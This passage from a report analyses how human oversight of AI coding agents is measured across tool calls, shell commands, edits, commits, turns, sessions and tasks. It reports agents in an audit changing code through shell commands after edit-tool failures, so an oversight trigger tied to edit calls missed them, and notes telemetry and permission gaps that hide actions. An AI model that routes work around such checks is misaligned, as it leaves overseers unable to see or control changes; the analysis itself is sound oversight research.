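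A call that starts a subagent can cover far more work than other tool calls. Claude Code records the start of a subagent as a call to a tool named Agent, which, as Zhu and colleagues note, can take minutes to finish. Suppose the main agent makes 10 calls, one of which starts a subagent that makes 50 more, and the developer approves three calls in all. Counting only the main agent's calls gives 0.30 approvals per call, and counting all 60 gives 0.05. The second figure better describes the agents' activity, but the first may be closer to the developer's view if she sees the main agent's progress and only a summary of the subagent's work.

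This affects Anthropic's public-API sample too. A subagent's calls reach the API as ordinary requests, and without a reliable way to link requests, an analyst can't tell that a person approved the work one level up. The opposite error is also possible, because a subagent's instructions come from another agent, and the model that classifies the call may mistake them for a person's.

In Claude Code, a question to the user is a tool call, and Zhu and colleagues list AskUserQuestion among the tools in their logs. When the agent asks which database to use and the developer replies, the question adds one tool call and the reply adds one oversight event. If an agent has made 40 calls with 8 oversight events and then asks 10 questions that the developer answers, the ratio of oversight events to tool calls rises from 8/40 to 18/50, or from 0.20 to 0.36. Leaving the questions out of the denominator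 would give 18/40, or 0.45. The difference is small for most sessions but grows for agents that consult people often, which are the ones a measure of oversight should describe well.

### Human steps over agent steps

All the ratios so far divide one kind of thing by another, such as prompts by calls. Research on web agents, which operate a browser, offers a ratio whose numerator and denominator have the same unit. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people to carry out 20 tasks each alongside an agent. Ten tasks were standard, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten themselves. Either the person or the agent could take each action in the browser, and the researchers recorded who took it. They call each of these actions a step, even when a person takes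 it, so a step in this study isn't a model step.

They define intervention intensity for a user as

intensity = human steps / agent steps

with both counts added up over all of that user's tasks. A separate measure, intervention frequency, divides the number of interventions by the total number of steps, where one intervention is an unbroken run of human steps. Suppose a task takes 14 agent steps and 6 human steps. The intensity is 6/14, or 0.43, however the human steps are arranged. The frequency is 1/20 if the person takes over once for six steps, and 6/20 if she steps in six times for one step each.

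Guo and colleagues report an intensity of 21.63 percent for the standard tasks and 16.06 percent for the tasks that people chose. People averaged 1.6 steps to the agent's 7.1 on the standard tasks, and 0.9 to 6.1 on the others. Dividing these averages gives 23 and 15 percent, close to the reported intensities. However, the caption to the results describes intensity as the percentage of human actions among all actions, which would give about 18 and 13 percent. The paper also gives totals of 1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps, which would put the intensity at 54 percent, but the averages imply only about 500 human steps over 400 tasks. The definition is clear, but these conflicts make the reported levels unsafe to compare with those from other studies.

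Counting the person's work and the agent's work in the same unit can keep their ratio stable when an interface changes. If a website spreads a form over three pages instead of one, the person and the agent both need more steps to fill it in, and the ratio stays the same if both counts grow by the same factor. Prompts per tool call does not have this advantage, because splitting the agent's work into smaller calls changes only the denominator. The ratio of steps also gives the person's share of the work. An intensity of r means that the person took r/(1 + r) of all the steps, so 0.25 corresponds to one step in five.

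Intensity also reflects how much a person did when she stepped in. Fixing a search filter may take one step and completing a purchase may take eight. Intensity counts those steps, whereas counting prompts or interruptions would score each intervention as one.

The effect of splitting cancels out only if it is the same on both sides. If the agent starts using a tool that fills in a whole form at once, while the person still fills it in field by field, the agent takes fewer steps and the intensity rises, although the person is no more involved than before. Programmatic calling could have this effect wherever an agent can use it and a person can't.

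A more basic objection is that human steps measure how much of the work people do themselves, which isn't the same as oversight. Guo and colleagues sorted their participants into four groups by how they intervened. People in the Takeover group stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves. Their steps raise the intensity, even though they were often doing the job rather than correcting the agent. Guo and colleagues partly address this by also measuring how often control returns to the agent after an intervention, which separates people who correct the agent from people who replace it. Neither measure captures monitoring by people who watch the agent without stepping in.

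For coding agents, the equivalent would be the developer's own file edits and commands divided by the agent's. Session logs contain the agent's edits and commands, but the developer makes most of hers in her editor and her own terminal, so someone would have to record her work there and link it to the session.

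## Shell commands, file edits and commits

A count of tool calls measures how often an agent asked the harness to do something, not how much changed as a result. Counting the programs that ran, the files that changed, or the commits the agent made comes closer to measuring the results.

### Shell commands

A shell is a program that starts other programs from lines of text. Zhu and colleagues found that running commands was the most common use of tools in both Claude Code and Codex. A tool call passes one piece of text to the shell, but the text can start many programs, because the shell has operators that join commands:

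- `&&` runs the next command only if the one before it succeeded, and `||` runs it only if the one before it failed.
- `;` or a new line runs the next command either way.
- `|`, called a pipe, passes the output of one program to the next while both run.
- `&` leaves a command running in the background and moves straight on.

In the worked session, the 25 shell calls contained 60 commands. If an analyst counts commands instead of shell calls, the session has 75 actions (60 commands, 8 file edits and 7 file reads) instead of 40. The 8 oversight events then come to 0.11 per action instead of 0.20, which makes the developer appear to have overseen the agent about half as closely.

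The effect on coverage is harder to predict. Suppose all four of her approvals were for shell calls, so that she approved 16 percent of those calls. The four calls contained between 4 and 39 of the 60 commands, since each of the other 21 calls contained at least one. She therefore approved between 7 and 65 percent of the commands, and only the text of the calls can narrow that range.

Counting commands requires a rule for where one ends and the next begins. Claude Code and Codex have such rules because both check commands against lists of what the agent may do. A developer who allows `git add`, which marks files to be saved, would not want that permission to cover `git add . && rm -rf /`, which then deletes everything on the computer. Both harnesses split this line and check each part, but they split some other lines differently.

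Claude Code splits a line at all the operators listed above. According to Anthropic, it also finds forbidden commands inside loops and other nested structures. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line only if it consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the line sends output to a file, uses a variable or wildcard, or contains a loop, Codex treats the whole line as one command. OpenAI calls its rules experimental and warns that they may change.

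Neither company offers these rules as a way of counting actions, and an analyst who used them to count would get different totals for some lines depending on which company's rules they applied. In the examples below, `npm` runs a project's own scripts, `>` sends output to a file, and `black` reformats Python code.

| Line | Parts by Claude Code's rule | Parts by Codex's rule | Programs the line starts |
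|---|---|---|---|
| `npm run build && npm test` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `npm run build && npm test > out.txt` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `npm start & npm test` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `for f in a.py b.py c.py; do black $f; done` | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| `python update.py` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that habitually saves its test results to a file would therefore seem to run fewer commands under Codex's rule than under Claude Code's. GitHub uses a third rule in its own agent workflows, described in its *Bash Command Parser Specification*. This rule takes the first word of each part of a pipeline, skips keywords such as `for` and `done`, and drops repeated names. For example, `cat log.txt | grep error | grep login | wc -l` counts the log entries that mention both "error" and "login". Claude Code's and Codex's rules split it into four parts, but GitHub's rule yields only three names because `grep` appears twice.

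These rules all count from the text of the line, so none of them gives the number of programs that ran. In `npm test || npm install`, the second command runs only if the tests fail. A loop over every Python file in a folder contains one command in the text, but the shell may run it three times or 300. A server that the agent starts in the background is one command whether it runs for a second or a day.

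Scripts cause the largest gap. An agent could write all 60 commands of the worked session into a script, and running it would count as one command under either product's rule. Shell commands therefore pass the splitting test only when the agent writes them directly on the command line.

Splitting a line doesn't give the developer more chances to step in, since the harness still asks her about the whole line. But if she chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. One answer, counted as a single approval, can therefore allow five kinds of command in all future sessions on that project.

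Claude Code normally runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking the user, such as `ls`, which lists files, and `grep`, which searches them. If 30 of the 60 commands in the worked session only read files, excluding them would double the density from 0.13 to 0.27 events per command. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring oversight of changes, but a poor choice when measuring oversight of what the agent reads, such as private records.

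Counting the commands in a shell call also requires the text of the call. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a guide to Claude Code's telemetry, the basic trace record for a shell call names only the first program in the line, and only if that program is on a fixed list. A call that runs `git status && rm -rf build` appears under `git`, with no mention of the deletion. An organisation has to switch on detailed logging to keep the full line. The public TraceLab data omit the text of tool inputs, so outside analysts can't split those shell calls into commands.

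Commands are still a useful unit for an analyst who has the full text, especially for prompts, as the two agents with the same three commands showed. To compare products, the analyst should apply the same splitting rule to both sets of logs and report the number of scripts separately.

### File edits

A file edit, in the narrow sense that harnesses use, is one call to a tool for changing files. Claude Code has three such tools. Edit changes part of a file, Write creates or replaces a whole file, and NotebookEdit changes a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results.

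Claude Code's telemetry includes a counter for permission decisions on these three tools. Anthropic describes it as rising when a user accepts or rejects a call to one of them. It also rises when nobody was asked, so the total alone does not measure oversight. Each decision has a label for its source, and the label "config" means that a setting, a rule or an earlier answer determined the decision without a prompt.

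Suppose the developer in the worked session is asked about the first of the 8 file edits and allows edits for the rest of the session. The counter shows 8 accepted edits, one labeled as the user's choice and seven labeled "config". If an analyst ignores the labels, the developer appears to have approved each edit individually, although she answered only one question.

Filtering by label solves this for interactive Claude Code sessions. It fails for sessions that run without the interactive interface or through the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building programs on top of Claude Code. In those sessions, edits that an earlier answer allows carry the same label as the answer itself, so the same 8 edits would look like 8 human decisions even after filtering. An organisation that moved its work from interactive sessions to programs built with the toolkit could see its measured oversight rise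 for this reason alone.

The counter also leaves out every file that the agent changes through the shell. An agent can replace text in a file with `sed`, copy one file over another, or run a script that rewrites a whole folder, all without calling an editing tool. Claude Code's undo feature has a similar gap. It saves a checkpoint before each prompt so that the developer can go back, but according to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, it tracks only edits made with the same three tools. Anthropic warns that the feature can't undo changes made by shell commands and usually doesn't capture subagents' edits.

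Claude Code applies the developer's rules for edits to some changes that it leaves out of its count of decisions on edits. If a shell command sends its output into a file, Claude Code checks that file against those rules, as if the agent had used an editing tool. Rules that forbid edits also apply to some familiar shell commands, including `sed`. Neither the file rules nor the count covers a Python script that opens files itself.

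### How often agents edit outside the editing tool

*Before the First Edit?* (Thupakula, 2026) examined this gap in published logs from PAUSE, a system that stops a coding agent when it first asks to edit source code and gives it a plan before it continues. PAUSE's developers tested it with several harnesses and noted that, in the Pi harness, changes made through the shell could bypass the trigger.

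The trigger fired in 261 of 500 Pi runs. In 136 of the other 239, the agent still finished with changes to a Python file that had existed before the run. Thupakula sorted these 136 runs by the evidence in their logs:

| Evidence in the log | Runs |
|---|---|
| A shell command that appears to write to a changed file, and no successful call to the editing tool | 75 |
| A successful call to the editing tool | 14 |
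| Neither | 47 |

A wider search explained most of the 47. In 22, the agent had used a command to copy or move a file onto one of the changed files. In 24 of the other 25, it had written Python code that named a changed file.

The agents seem to have turned to the shell because the editing tool kept failing. In 128 of the 136 runs, a call to edit one of the changed files returned an error, and in 125 of those the cause was the same formatting mistake. In one run, the agent made three failed edit calls on a file and then used `sed` on it twice without an error. A count of edit calls for that run would include the three failed calls and omit the `sed` commands that probably changed the file.

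PAUSE's logs don't include copies of the files at each step, so they don't directly show whether a shell command changed a file. Thupakula calls the shell commands candidates because a command that names a file may leave it unchanged. Stronger evidence exists for only seven runs, in which the agent read the same part of a file immediately before and after a shell command and got different text. Separately, all 14 runs with successful edits changed files outside the folders that PAUSE seems to have watched, although Thupakula had to infer the list of folders from an unused passage in the source of the PAUSE paper.

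These figures don't show how common shell edits are in everyday use, which remains unknown. Thupakula selected the 136 runs because the trigger had missed them, and they all come from a single harness whose editing tool was rejecting badly formatted calls. In Thupakula's own experiments with small models on a laptop, 51 runs changed a Python file, and in all of them the first change came through the editing tool. Those agents aren't typical either, because their shell was restricted. Thupakula also worked alone, used AI tools for preliminary checks of the logs, and has not released the code. The finding that an agent can change source code without a successful edit call is still secure, because the 136 runs ended with changed code but had no successful edit calls.

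An analyst could look for the missing edits by searching the text of shell commands. SI2CA, a second system in the audit, does this with a fixed list of strings that suggest a command is writing to a file. Thupakula tested the list on 30 shell actions, many of them chosen to be difficult. The list identified 6 of the 21 actions that changed source code and wrongly flagged 3 of the 9 that didn't. One weakness was that it included `python -c`, which runs a short program typed on the command line, but not `python3 -c`, which does the same thing.

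Comparing a digital fingerprint of each file before and after every action gave the right answer for all 39 actions in the test, including the 30 shell actions. A reliable count of edits therefore requires checking the files themselves. A harness could do this at every step, but an analyst with only an old session log can't.

### Edit calls, files and lines

Analysts can measure changes to code by counting edit calls, files touched or lines changed. Each touched file counts once, however many times the agent changed its contents. Lines changed are usually the lines added plus the lines removed, so replacing one line with another counts as two.

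Suppose the 8 edit calls in the worked session changed 150 lines in 4 files, and one of the shell commands ran a formatter that changed the layout of 300 lines in 10 other files.

| What one counts | Editing tools only | With the formatter |
|---|---|---|
| Edit calls | 8 | 8 |
| Files touched | 4 | 14 |
| Lines changed | 150 | 450 |
| Oversight events per edit call | 1 | 1 |
| Oversight events per file touched | 2 | 0.57 |
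| Oversight events per 100 lines changed | 5.3 | 1.8 |

Edit calls are the easiest of the three to log, and they match the points at which a harness can ask for approval, but their number depends heavily on the model and the tools. One model may rewrite a file with a single Write call, while another makes ten small Edit calls to reach the same text. Codex's main editing tool applies patches, which are lists of changes that can cover several files, so one call in Codex may correspond to several in Claude Code.

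Counts of files touched and lines changed don't have this problem if the analyst compares the project before and after the work. The comparison gives the same result whether the agent used an editing tool, `sed` or a script. It misses anything the agent changed and then changed back. Thupakula also points out that Git, the program most developers use to keep a project's history, leaves some newly created files out of its ordinary comparison, so an analyst has to include them explicitly.

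The number of lines changed comes closest to measuring how much a reviewer has to read, but it is a rough guide to how much care the work needs. Renaming a function may change 200 lines that a reviewer can check at a glance, while one changed line in password-checking code may deserve an hour. A code generator can also add thousands of lines that nobody expects to read.

Some published figures use net lines, which are lines added minus lines removed. These figures don't show how much existing code an agent rewrote, since replacing 500 lines with 500 new ones gives a net figure of zero. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by a company that sells engineering analytics, reports about 11,800 net lines per turn for long turns in which people were barely active, and about 1,000 for long turns in which they were active for more than half the time. The difference could mean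 that less supervision lets agents write more code, but Jellyfish acknowledges that it could also reflect the kind of task, or agents that drift away from a stable solution.

### Commits and pull requests

Developers usually save commits, which are sets of changes to a project, on a branch, a line of work separate from the main version. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch, or add its changes to the main version. Colleagues can read the changes, comment on them and ask for corrections before someone accepts the proposal.

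Commits are an appealing unit for measuring oversight because they mark work that someone thought worth keeping and leave a permanent record outside the harness. Claude Code's telemetry separately counts the commits and pull requests that Claude Code creates. If a developer commits from her own terminal, neither count changes, even if the agent wrote every line.

The number of commits depends on habit. The work in the worked session could reach the project's history in several ways, with the same 8 oversight events each time:

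| How the team saves the work | Commits | Oversight events per commit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits after each of its 8 file edits | 8 | 1 |
| The agent commits twice, as in the original session | 2 | 4 |
| The team combines all the commits into one when it merges | 1 | 8 |
| The developer commits by hand, and the analyst counts only the agent's commits | 0 | undefined |

Developers call the third practice squashing. It makes the main history easier to read, but analysts can then count the same work differently depending on which record they use. Claude Code's telemetry shows two commits where the project's main history shows one. With detailed logging on, the telemetry includes each commit's identifier, but squashing creates a new commit with a new identifier, so an analyst has to go through the pull request to match the original commits to the squashed one.

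Teams can set their own commit convention in an agent's standing instructions, and a harness maker can change the default in an update. Either change can suddenly multiply the number of commits. If a team prefers to commit only on request, the developer may also type a separate prompt for each commit. Two such prompts in the worked session would raise the oversight events from 8 to 10, although both would be routine bookkeeping.

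A commit is also a poor guide to risk because it affects only the developer's copy of the project until someone pushes it to a shared server, where other people can see it. Anthropic's documentation gives example settings that let Claude Code commit without asking but refuse commands that begin with `git push`. A team with those settings would have many commits with no human approval, but the agent would have little opportunity to affect the shared project.

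Some agent work produces no commits, such as searching the literature, analysing a dataset, restarting a failed server or looking through logs for the cause of a fault. Jellyfish describes one agent that ran a job every ten minutes to check on something, without producing any output. Such agents may need close oversight, particularly in operations work, where a mistaken command can take a service offline.

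Sessions without commits distort the number of oversight events per commit whether analysts include or exclude them. Suppose one session has 8 oversight events and 2 commits, and another, spent on operations work, has 6 events and no commits. Leaving out the second session gives 4 events per commit but omits the operations work. Including it gives 14 events over 2 commits, or 7 per commit, but attributes oversight of the operations work to unrelated commits.

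### Commits per turn

Jellyfish Research has published commit rates for turns of different lengths. It defines a turn as a run of minutes in which the agent is active, with human input at either end. Jellyfish combined Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records, and the commit data come only from customers who had connected their GitHub accounts to Jellyfish.

| Turns, by length | Commits per turn | Merged pull requests per turn | Turns per commit |
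|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 90 percent | 0.020 | 0.016 | 50 |
| Longest 0.1 percent | 0.404 | 0.178 | 2.5 |

Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. However, the longest turns lasted over an hour, so the figures don't show that those agents committed more often per minute of work. People probably also give agents longer jobs when they expect a substantial result.

The last column matters most for oversight. Since human input comes before almost every turn, turns per commit is roughly the number of times a person gave input for each commit. On that reading, people were 20 times as involved in each commit in the shortest turns as in the longest. But the short turns must include many questions, explanations and small experiments that nobody meant to commit. At 0.020 commits per turn, at least 98 percent of turns had no commit. The ratio counts the human input in all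 those turns as oversight of the few that did.

A developer may also spend ten short turns on a feature and commit it in the last. Jellyfish doesn't explain how it matched commits and pull requests to turns, so it isn't clear whether the other nine would get any credit. The shortest turns had 8 merged pull requests for every 10 commits, and the longest had 4.4. Squashing, different habits or the matching method could each contribute to that difference.

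The figures show that the number of turns per commit varies, so using a single average to convert prompts per turn into prompts per commit could be off by a factor of 20 for some kinds of work.

### From approving to reviewing

Changing the denominator to commits or pull requests also changes what belongs in the numerator. People approve a command before it runs, but they review a commit after the agent has made it. Approval can prevent harm on the developer's own machine, such as a deleted folder. Review comes too late for that, but it can keep a faulty change out of the main version, and it lets the reviewer judge all parts of the change together.

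A team can hold a pull request merge, like a bank payment, until a person approves it. GitHub has a setting that requires this approval. The check happens outside the agent's harness and works the same way for Claude Code, Codex or a human programmer. The share of merged pull requests with at least one human review is therefore a measure of coverage that means roughly the same thing across agent products. A team can still change this share by splitting one large pull request into five small ones, and reviewers may approve small ones more readily.

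Analysts also need to define what counts as one review. Suppose a colleague reads a pull request, leaves three comments, requests corrections, then reads the corrected version and approves it. An analyst could count one review, two readings, three comments or five recorded acts (the comments, the request and the approval). Many teams also have a second model comment on pull requests. Its comments are recorded alongside those of colleagues, so an analyst measuring human oversight has to exclude them.

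The account that opens the pull request can also matter, because GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests they opened. A developer who carefully reads her agent's changes can record that as an approval if the agent has its own account, but not if it works through hers. Two products could therefore produce different review coverage for developers who check their agents' work equally well.

Developers can also review an agent's finished work instead of approving each tool call. For example, two developers' agents might each build the same feature in 40 tool calls and submit it as one pull request. The first developer lets every call run without approval, then reads all the changes and requests two corrections before merging them. The second approves each call and merges the result without reading it. An analyst who reported only approvals per call (0 for the first developer, 1 for the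 second) would conclude that the second developer oversaw the agent more closely. An analyst who reported only reviews per pull request (1 for the first, 0 for the second) would conclude that the first did.

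## Turns, sessions and tasks

Those two developers are easy to compare because their agents built the same feature. Logs are rarely sorted by piece of work, so analysts group an agent's actions into turns, sessions or tasks. The companies and researchers who publish figures differ on where these units begin and end.

### Where a turn begins and ends

Anthropic counts a turn from when Claude Code begins to work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Jellyfish Research uses telemetry that records activity minute by minute. Its turns start with the first minute of agent activity after a minute of user activity and end just before the next minute of user activity. In the TraceLab data, Zhu and colleagues count the model steps started by a user message, which they call user-initiated. This count leaves out messages typed while the agent is working.

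An invented 20-minute session shows how far these rules diverge. In minute 0, a developer asks an agent to add a date filter to a web page. In minute 3, without stopping the agent, she adds that the help text needs updating too. In minute 6, the agent uses its question tool to ask which date format she prefers, and she answers in minute 8. In minute 12, she interrupts the agent because it is editing the wrong file, and names the right one. The agent finishes in minute 20.

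| Rule | Minutes in which a turn begins | Turns | Share of turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0, 8, 12 | 3 | 33% |
| Jellyfish Research | 1, 4, 9, 13 | 4 | 25% |
| Zhu and colleagues, by user-initiated steps | 0, 12 | 2 | 50% |
| SyFI, when timing turns | 0, 3, 12 | 3 | 33% |

Under Anthropic's rule, the remark in minute 3 doesn't start a new turn because the agent never stopped. Jellyfish's rule splits the turn there because the developer was active in that minute. The answer in minute 8 doesn't start a user-initiated step because it returns to the model as the question tool's result. SyFI's rule for timing turns, read literally, starts a new turn at the remark in minute 3 because a model step follows that message.

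The last two rules give nearly the same totals for TraceLab, where sessions average 9.2 turns and 8.9 user-initiated steps. The gap of about 3 percent presumably comes from messages that people typed mid-run and messages that the model never answered.

The rules diverge more for agents that ask many questions. Suppose a developer interrupts an agent once in a session of two turns, so half the turns have an interruption. If the agent had also stopped to ask four questions, the session would have six turns under Anthropic's rule. The share with an interruption would fall to 17 percent, even though the developer would have had more say in the work.

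Claude Code's median turn lasts only around 45 seconds, so a rule that works in whole minutes can't separate many turns. A developer who asks three questions and gets three answers within a minute has completed three turns by Anthropic's rule and at most one by Jellyfish's. Approvals could instead split one turn into several in Jellyfish's data, if the telemetry records a keypress on a permission prompt as user activity. Developers who approve every command would then seem to have many short turns.

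Under Jellyfish's definition, a turn also contains no user activity. Yet Jellyfish sorts turns by the share of time a person was active, and for some turns that share exceeds 50 percent. Jellyfish explains that it condensed turns into sessions to analyse supervision, so those figures may describe sessions.

### Interruptions per turn

Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. The figures come from interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so even the most experienced had used the product for only about five months when Anthropic published the study.

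Anthropic reads the rise as a sign of active monitoring, but longer turns could produce it too. If a person has the same small chance h of interrupting at every step, and a turn has n steps, then

share of turns interrupted = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If new users' turns have 10 steps, an interruption rate of 5 percent corresponds to a chance of about 0.5 percent at each step. With the same chance per step, experienced users would reach 9 percent if their turns had about 18 steps, and they would be no quicker to step in than new users. Turn length varies widely. In the TraceLab data, the median turn has 2 tool calls and one turn in a hundred has 113 or more.

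Anthropic raises the related possibility that experienced users take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also points out that Claude Code asks new users to approve actions by default, so part of the change may come from the product's settings. It does not expect the pattern to carry over unchanged to fields where checking an agent's work is harder than running a test.

People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with control. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. In 7 percent, users had received enough help to carry on alone, and in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code. If these shares hold for experienced users, about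 3 of the 9 interruptions they make per 100 turns supply context or a correction.

### What counts as one session

Sessions vary in length even more than turns do. The median TraceLab session has one turn, but one in ten has 18 or more and one in a hundred has at least 137. The mean is 9.2 turns, so the shorter half of the sessions contains only about 5 percent of all turns and the longest 1 percent contains at least a seventh.

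Coverage per session mostly describes short exchanges, because a session with one turn counts as much as a session with 137. The median session has one oversight prompt if the analyst counts the opening prompt as oversight, and none otherwise.

The number of sessions depends on whether a break ends a session. Suppose the developer in the worked session closes the program for lunch and resumes afterwards. Jellyfish Research describes a session as a single continuous run of the Claude Code program, which would make two sessions with an average of 4 oversight events each. Zhu and colleagues describe a session as lasting as long as the agent keeps its accumulated context, which suggests one session with 8 events.

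Resuming a session can also put old messages back into a log. SyFI times turns with a rule designed to skip stale or resumed messages, but an analyst who counted every user message could count the same prompt twice. People may also never close a session. One TraceLab session in a hundred stayed open for more than eight days, and SyFI notes that a session often spans several problems.

Another difficulty comes from compaction. When the context nears the limit of what the model can read, the harness replaces it with a summary and the work continues. Zhu and colleagues identified compactions from the amount of text going into the model. They looked for a drop of at least 64,000 tokens in one step, starting from at least 75 percent of the session's peak, with no return to 75 percent of the earlier level within three steps. They found compactions in 9.7 percent of sessions and kept each session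 whole. If they had started a new session at every compaction, the totals would have looked like this:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions as counted | 2,676 | 1,589 | 4,265 |
| Sessions with at least one compaction | 4.5% | 18.4% | 9.7% |
| Compactions | 284 | 1,235 | 1,519 |
| Sessions if each compaction began a new one | 2,960 | 2,824 | 5,784 |
| Resulting change in oversight events per session | −10% | −44% | −26% |

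Splitting sessions at each compaction would make Codex users appear to oversee each session much less, only because Codex has a shorter context and compacts more often. There is some case for splitting, since after a compaction the agent has just a summary of what came before, and an earlier instruction still guides it only if the summary includes it. However, 86.5 percent of the compactions happened in the middle of a turn, so most of the new sessions would begin without a human message.

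Density and coverage also depend on whether subagents count as separate sessions. Suppose an agent starts three subagents, and the developer intervenes four times, always in the main conversation. If all the work counts as one session, the density is 4 events per session and the coverage is 100 percent. If the harness logs each subagent as a separate session, the density falls to 1 and the coverage to 25 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use agents, includes subagents in the number of agents that a researcher runs at the same time. A researcher with four agents running may therefore have started only one of them.

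### Interventions per session at Anthropic

Among Anthropic staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The interruption rates of 5 and 9 percent come from interactive users who signed up after 19 September. The two results point in opposite directions, but they don't conflict. The interruption rates are the share of turns that were interrupted, compared between users with different amounts of experience. The staff figures compare the average number of interventions per session in two different months, and the length of those sessions is unknown.

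The interruption rate per turn and the average number of interventions per session are hard to compare. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions, a typical session had about four turns. If people interrupted 9 percent of those turns, the average session would have about 0.4 interruptions, far fewer than the staff's average of 3.3 interventions. Either "interventions" include much more than interruptions, or the staff's sessions are very different from those in the later study. The first seems likelier, since 3.3 is close to the number of prompts in a typical session, but Anthropic doesn't define an intervention.

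Two studies of the same staff give different figures for August 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic published *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which drew on 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. Between those months, the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The other study's August figure is 5.4 interventions per session. Joining the two series in one graph would show oversight rising by nearly a third in August solely because the data switched from one study to the other.

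Anthropic interpreted the fall in human turns as suggesting that a given task needed less human input than before. That inference holds only if each transcript covers one task or about the same amount of work. If a feature takes six human prompts, a developer who builds it in one session produces one transcript with six human turns, while a developer who starts a new session for each half produces two transcripts with three turns each. The average number of turns per transcript halves, even though the feature still takes six prompts. A shift toward splitting work across more sessions is plausible, since some of the engineers Anthropic interviewed already ran several copies of Claude at once.

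The study also contains evidence for Anthropic's claim that Claude Code did more between human messages. The average complexity of the work, which Anthropic estimated on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.2 to 3.8. The longest unbroken run of tool calls in a transcript rose on average from 9.8 to 21.2. If staff had just cut the same work into smaller sessions, those runs should have become shorter or stayed the same. However, these figures don't establish how much of the fall in human turns came from Claude Code doing more between messages.

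### What a task adds and what it costs

Counting by task avoids most of the trouble with sessions. A feature is one task whether the developer builds it in one session or three, with or without subagents. Events per task also come closest to measuring how much human help an agent needed to finish something, which many readers want to know. But someone has to judge where each task starts and ends and, usually, whether it succeeded.

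METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives an idea of the judgement involved. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. One model, GPT-4o, shortened the long transcripts by summarising what the agent did. GPT-5 then read the shortened versions, identified the successful and failed subtasks, and estimated the time for the successful output. Its instructions were to leave out three kinds of work:

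- failed tasks, meaning work that the user explicitly disapproved of
- work that would not exist without AI, such as setting up subagents
- abandoned work, as when a user asks for one thing and then switches to another

These exclusions make sense for measuring time saved, but in an oversight ratio they would discard some of the closest supervision, since a user who explicitly disapproves of an agent's work has overseen it. Suppose a developer types three prompts about one approach, gives up on it and completes the work with two prompts about another. An analyst who drops the abandoned work would count two prompts for the successful task, and one who keeps it would count five.

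Anthropic took a simpler approach in its June 2026 study, treating each session as one piece of work. A model read each transcript and judged whether the person had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed, or had no clear goal. Anthropic excluded the sessions with no clear goal, 7.7 percent of the total, from its analysis of success. A stricter measure, verified success, also required firm evidence, such as a commit that matched the work, passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

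The two measures give very different numbers of successful tasks. Among users whom the model rated as having at least intermediate expertise, 91 to 92 percent of sessions were at least a partial success, but only 28 to 33 percent were verified successes. If 100 such sessions contained 400 prompts, that would be about 4 prompts per successful task under the looser measure and about 13 under the stricter one.

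The stricter measure also makes the numerator and denominator depend on each other, because a user who types "that works" adds a message to the log and may turn the session into a verified success. Anthropic suspects that such confirmations partly explain why managers had the highest rate of verified success of any occupation, since managers may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. The model's judgements are also hard to check. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for people's labels to serve as the correct answer.

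OpenAI reported in September 2026 that over half of its researchers' successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An agent classified whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have taken, so they measure the task's difficulty, not the agent's running time. OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

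The figure is the share of tasks with at least one intervention, so a task with one brief hint counts the same as a task with thirty corrections. The opening instruction can't count as an intervention, because every task has one and the share would then be 100 percent. Anthropic's count of human turns, by contrast, presumably includes the first prompt.

The figure covers only successful tasks, so it may not describe all the work that people delegated. Suppose agents succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, and people intervene in 33 of those 60, or 55 percent. If people also intervened in 36 of the 40 failed tasks to try to rescue them, the share with an intervention across all tasks would be 69 percent. If they intervened in only 8 of the failed tasks and gave up on the rest, it would be 41 percent.

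People can interrupt over half of tasks while interrupting a small share of turns. If they interrupt 9 percent of turns, and each turn is independent of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in a task passes 50 percent at 8 turns. If they interrupt 5 percent, it passes 50 percent at 14 turns. OpenAI's researchers and Anthropic's customers differ in too many ways to compare directly, but "over half of tasks" and "9 percent of turns" could describe the same behaviour.

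The measurement also depends on whether a task can span several sessions in the data. OpenAI's graph of success rates omits points with fewer than 50 sessions, which suggests that its classifier assessed each session separately. If so, when a researcher corrects an agent by closing the session and starting a new one with better instructions, the correction counts as an opening prompt rather than an intervention.

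### Runs with no person present

Some agent runs involve no one after they start. A script can launch Claude Code every night to check for outdated software, or start it whenever a test fails. Anthropic's June 2026 study excluded such runs. It covered interactive sessions in the command-line program, the desktop app and Claude.ai, but not use through other companies' code editors, software development kits, or the "headless" mode, in which Claude Code runs a single prompt and exits.

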